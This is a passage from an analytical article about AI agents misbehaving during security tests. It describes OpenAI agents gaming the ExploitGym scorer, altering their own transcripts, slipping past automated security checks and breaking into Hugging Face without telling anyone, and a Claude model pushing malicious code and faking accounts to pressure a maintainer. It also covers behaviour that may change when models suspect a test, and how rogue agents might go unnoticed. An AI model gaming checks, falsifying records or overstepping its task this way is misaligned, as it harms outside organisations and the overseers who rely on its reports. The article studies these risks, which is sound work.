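Governments have moved much more slowly. In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI for information about the incident, and asked Anthropic about tests in which its Claude model had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission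 was assessing the companies' replies. Even if the investigations start in December, almost five months will have passed since the break-in, which took a weekend. Regulators can't react in time to stop an incident like this, though they can change how companies prepare for the next one.

The Commission may not have the power to punish this one either. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers what a model does during a test (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Under the lawyers' narrower reading, the Act applies to a model only once a company offers it to customers, so it would not cover the period when OpenAI's agents gained all of their access.

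## What the agents believed about who was watching

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble for weeks before they stopped the agents. Wijk and colleagues searched the agents' reasoning for evidence that the agents had been trying to keep the staff calm. They found that the agents had put a great deal of effort into deceiving an observer, but the observer they had in mind was software that OpenAI wasn't running.

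### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Wijk, Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra, who works with Wijk at METR. Wijk and Greenblatt had both argued in 2024 that escaped agents would be hard to eliminate, so they were unlikely to play down what these agents could do. OpenAI didn't pay the investigators but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They spent six days at the company over three visits in July and August. Their agreement covered what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, but not how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI had responded.

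The investigators had a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning during a run. To check how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for their senders, and found the likely sender of 99. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

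The researchers had much less complete material on their second visit, when their roughly 285 transcripts held only about 30% of the activity. On the third visit, they learned that agents had altered some of the records and that their first search for deception had missed it. They were experienced and were looking for deception with the company's help, so a busy member of staff would probably have missed it too.

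Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for the three investigators to read, so AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The same model had powered about 5% of the attackers. The investigators caught it making mistakes and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details before publication, although the investigators say they noted any removal important to their conclusions.

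### A check that OpenAI hadn't implemented

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to reach a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and submit it to a scorer, the software that decides whether the agent has passed. Many tasks turned out to be impossible. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, late on 8 July, an agent suggested a way to get the right flag for any task without doing it. Another agent confirmed within hours that the method worked.

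The agents could then have submitted their flags. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded from it that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check, and submitting the flags would have earned the agents a perfect score.

Most of what the agents did next followed from this mistake. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they expected the scorer to find that moment in the transcript, and they warned newcomers not to look at theirs. An agent with an unusually large budget began coordinating the others and sent out hundreds of assignments. Groups of agents tried to swap the programs they were supposed to attack for easier ones, alter the records of their own actions, and interfere with the grading. These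 projects made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack grew out of the same work, because the agents hoped Hugging Face's private data would show how the scorer operated. The investigators used an AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since records of other attempts might also reveal how the scorer worked.

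The agents had trouble testing their belief because a run ended when its agent submitted an answer, so no agent could see its own result and tell the others. Some therefore gave up their chance of passing to run experiments that might send back information after their runs ended. One hesitated because it had a very large budget left, until other agents persuaded it to go ahead. By 11 July, these experiments had revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but the agents apparently never learned that the scorer wouldn't read their transcripts.

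In the earlier example, an agent taking batches of processors would stop too soon if it overestimated its risk of getting caught. OpenAI's agents overestimated how closely the scorer would examine them, but this led them to gather more access, because they thought they could use it to beat the check. If they had known there was no check, many would probably have submitted their flags on 9 July and never attacked Hugging Face. They would also have had little reason to attack if they had thought the check was unbeatable.

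These agents were clearly modelling an observer. They had an easy way to pass but spent days on a much harder one because of what they thought the scorer would see.

### Altered records

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, an agent successfully altered the record of what it did. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious test alterations and saw no agent use one to pass off a false solution, but they warn that subtler alterations would have been harder to spot. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some also tried to erase earlier entries, apparently without success.

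In every case the investigators saw, the agents explained the tampering as a way to fool the scorer, not a person. They also did not alter their reasoning, even though a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read it. One agent asked itself, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" OpenAI was logging them, and the investigators learned about the tampering partly by reading them. An agent that was seriously worried about human readers would presumably have disguised its reasoning first, since it states its plans there.

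A false record misleads everyone who relies on it, not only those the agent meant to deceive. If an agent had altered its transcript more extensively to impress the scorer, OpenAI's security staff would have read the same false account and could have missed something important, even if the agent had never thought about them.

### The people who could have stopped them

The agents did think about some observers that existed, though much less than about the scorer.

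| Observer | Did it exist? | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| A scorer that read transcripts | No | Days of work by hundreds of agents to fool it |
| Automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes | Frequent reasoning about how to get past them |
| People at Hugging Face and other targets | Yes | A few attempts to look harmless or trustworthy |
| OpenAI's staff | Yes | No strong example of an attempt to avoid them |

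The agents' reasoning about automated checks was short-sighted. An agent typically noticed a check when it blocked the next step, found a way past it and carried on. Attempts to mislead people were similarly limited. Some agents attached bland descriptions to malicious files. Another requested access to a dataset from a stolen account, which it chose because the account looked well established and the request was therefore more likely to succeed. These agents were predicting how people would respond, but only for a single decision, whereas hiding two months of growth from a security team would require predicting hundreds.

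Some agents didn't recognise opposition when they met it. When Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Most of the group had already stopped by then. Many, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One that had doubts concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other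 agents were the proper authority.

Agents that watched one another would give a company far more observers than it could hire, but in July about 1,200 agents could see the board and none reported it. OpenAI might get a better result by giving agents an obvious way to contact staff and telling them to use it, since that would remove the two excuses they gave. That might not be enough, because the agents also cared enough about helping one another that many gave up their own chances to do so.

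The agents rarely wrote about people in their reasoning, but that doesn't prove they never thought about them. An agent can act on a consideration without writing it down, and an AI that reads the reasoning sympathetically may miss some of what was written. OpenAI's own search for severe deception had found nothing notable, but it was unfinished when the investigators left. Still, these agents wrote freely about cheating, stolen passwords and altering records, so it would be odd if they had been equally worried about OpenAI's staff and hardly ever mentioned it.

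### Whether agents like these could survive opposition

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start and sustain a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them.

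The events of July fit this judgement fairly well. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they weren't a rogue deployment in the full sense, but hundreds of them were pursuing a project that nobody had approved. The project was also fragile, since it lost most of its members when their runs stopped. But the agents were trying to pass a test rather than stay running, so their collapse is weak evidence of how long a group that wanted to survive would last.

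METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published one by early December. Its reviews since the earlier assessment have been narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single company's account of its own risks and was, by its own description, relatively lightweight. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with AI systems that speed up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

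The agents' abilities have meanwhile grown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The spring conclusion about robustness may therefore be too reassuring now, and METR's later reviews don't replace it.

### Models that suspect a test

While OpenAI was investigating its agents, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a similar problem in its own tests. It had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*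 (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed because unusual amounts of data were leaving its research systems.

Mythos 5 needed some idea of what would sway the maintainer to create the fake accounts, but it also wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how firmly it held this view. They simulated the moment before the attack and added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model would usually say, if asked, that an attack was harmful and outside its task. After 16, it still attacked in every observed run. When they also added an explicit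 instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among newer Claude models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also mentioned much more often that somebody might be testing them, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer models behave better or just recognise tests better.

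Suppose a newer model is exactly like Mythos 5 except that it never attacks when it suspects a test, and attacks in 60% of the remaining runs. It would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs to bring its overall attack rate down to 1%. On this rough estimate, better behaviour probably explains part of the drop, unless the newer models recognise almost every test. They might, since a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

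Believing that its environment is fake doesn't affect a model in the same way as believing that someone is judging its behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated, and it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. A low attack rate can also have nothing to do with observers. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but the main reason it gave for stopping was practical difficulty, so it might well have gone further if the attack had been easier.

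If recognition does explain much of the drop, the newer Claude models hold back when they suspect an observer, which is the opposite of how OpenAI's agents respond. That is better for anyone nearby, but it makes tests less informative. A model that gathers resources only when it thinks nobody is checking would look safest to the people who check most carefully, even if it had no long-term plan to deceive them.

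### Going unnoticed without trying

So far, the agents that went unnoticed for longest don't seem to have relied much on modelling who was watching. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide evidence of what it had done. Even so, the company found three of the cases only when it searched about 141,000 old transcripts in July 2026. That search missed the fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August.

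A break-in therefore went unnoticed for about seven months without any concealment, because nobody had looked in the right place. This is strong evidence that inattention can keep a break-in from being noticed even when the agent does nothing skilful to hide it. It is weaker evidence that an agent could accumulate resources unnoticed, because the test had finished and nothing more was being acquired. An agent that rented more processors every week would have given people repeated reasons to look.

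An agent's mistakes can also help it avoid detection. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Wentworth warned that an overseer might search an AI's reasoning for a plot and find none. In this case, the overseer would also have found a reassuring explanation, which the model may itself have believed.

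Agents' ethical objections can also help them go unnoticed. During the July attack, one of OpenAI's agents found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked on the message board for permission. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. An odd email might also have alerted someone outside OpenAI.

In other cases the agents' reasons are unknown. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as another message board and made some of their edits while posing as its administrator. They may have been trying to reassure readers, or they may have copied the behavior without any such purpose. Few people still read the wiki, so the agents might have escaped notice without the disguise.

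Luck of this kind can keep some agents running for a long time. If each week there is a 5% chance that somebody looks closely enough at an agent to stop it, the agent has about a 7% chance of lasting a year. Out of 1,000 equally careless agents, about 70 would last that long, and anyone who found one of them might mistake its luck for great cunning.

The agents' odds get worse if people learn from the ones they catch. After ten weeks, people would have caught about 400 of the 1,000. If they then looked harder and raised the weekly chance of catching each agent to 20%, probably none of the rest would last the year. This estimate also assumes that agents don't become more conspicuous as they grow, which favors the agents.

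An agent that follows a known rule depends less on luck, but it has to be right about which rules people apply. OpenAI's agents took their idea of the scorer from a published paper, but the company was running the test differently, so they expected a check that wasn't there. An agent that relied on published limits could just as easily miss an unpublished check, such as a firewall that reacts to a particular kind of traffic, as Alibaba's did to ROME's mining.

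The hardest case is an agent that keeps growing while several observers watch it, compare what they know and change their methods. The agent couldn't rely for long on luck or on rules it already knew, so it would have to keep predicting what each observer would do next. The argument that quiet accumulation takes strategic skill is most convincing in this case, but none of the agents in these investigations has been shown to keep growing under such conditions.

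That may be because they had no reason to, not because they couldn't. The July agents adapted quickly to one another. When agents on the board began to worry about impersonation, within hours some were signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them. They also agreed on who could approve or veto risky actions. Most of them were trying to pass one test, and had little reason to care what OpenAI's staff would think a month later. By Carlsmith's reasoning, an AI with longer-term aims would have more reason to use the same abilities on people.

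The agents forecast poorly, however. Hundreds of them worked on the scorer for days and were still wrong about the most important fact. They also tried to predict when the computers they ran on would restart. One agent, with very little evidence, told the others what time to prepare for, but the restart didn't come. Two large waves of restarts did come, and the agents weren't expecting them.
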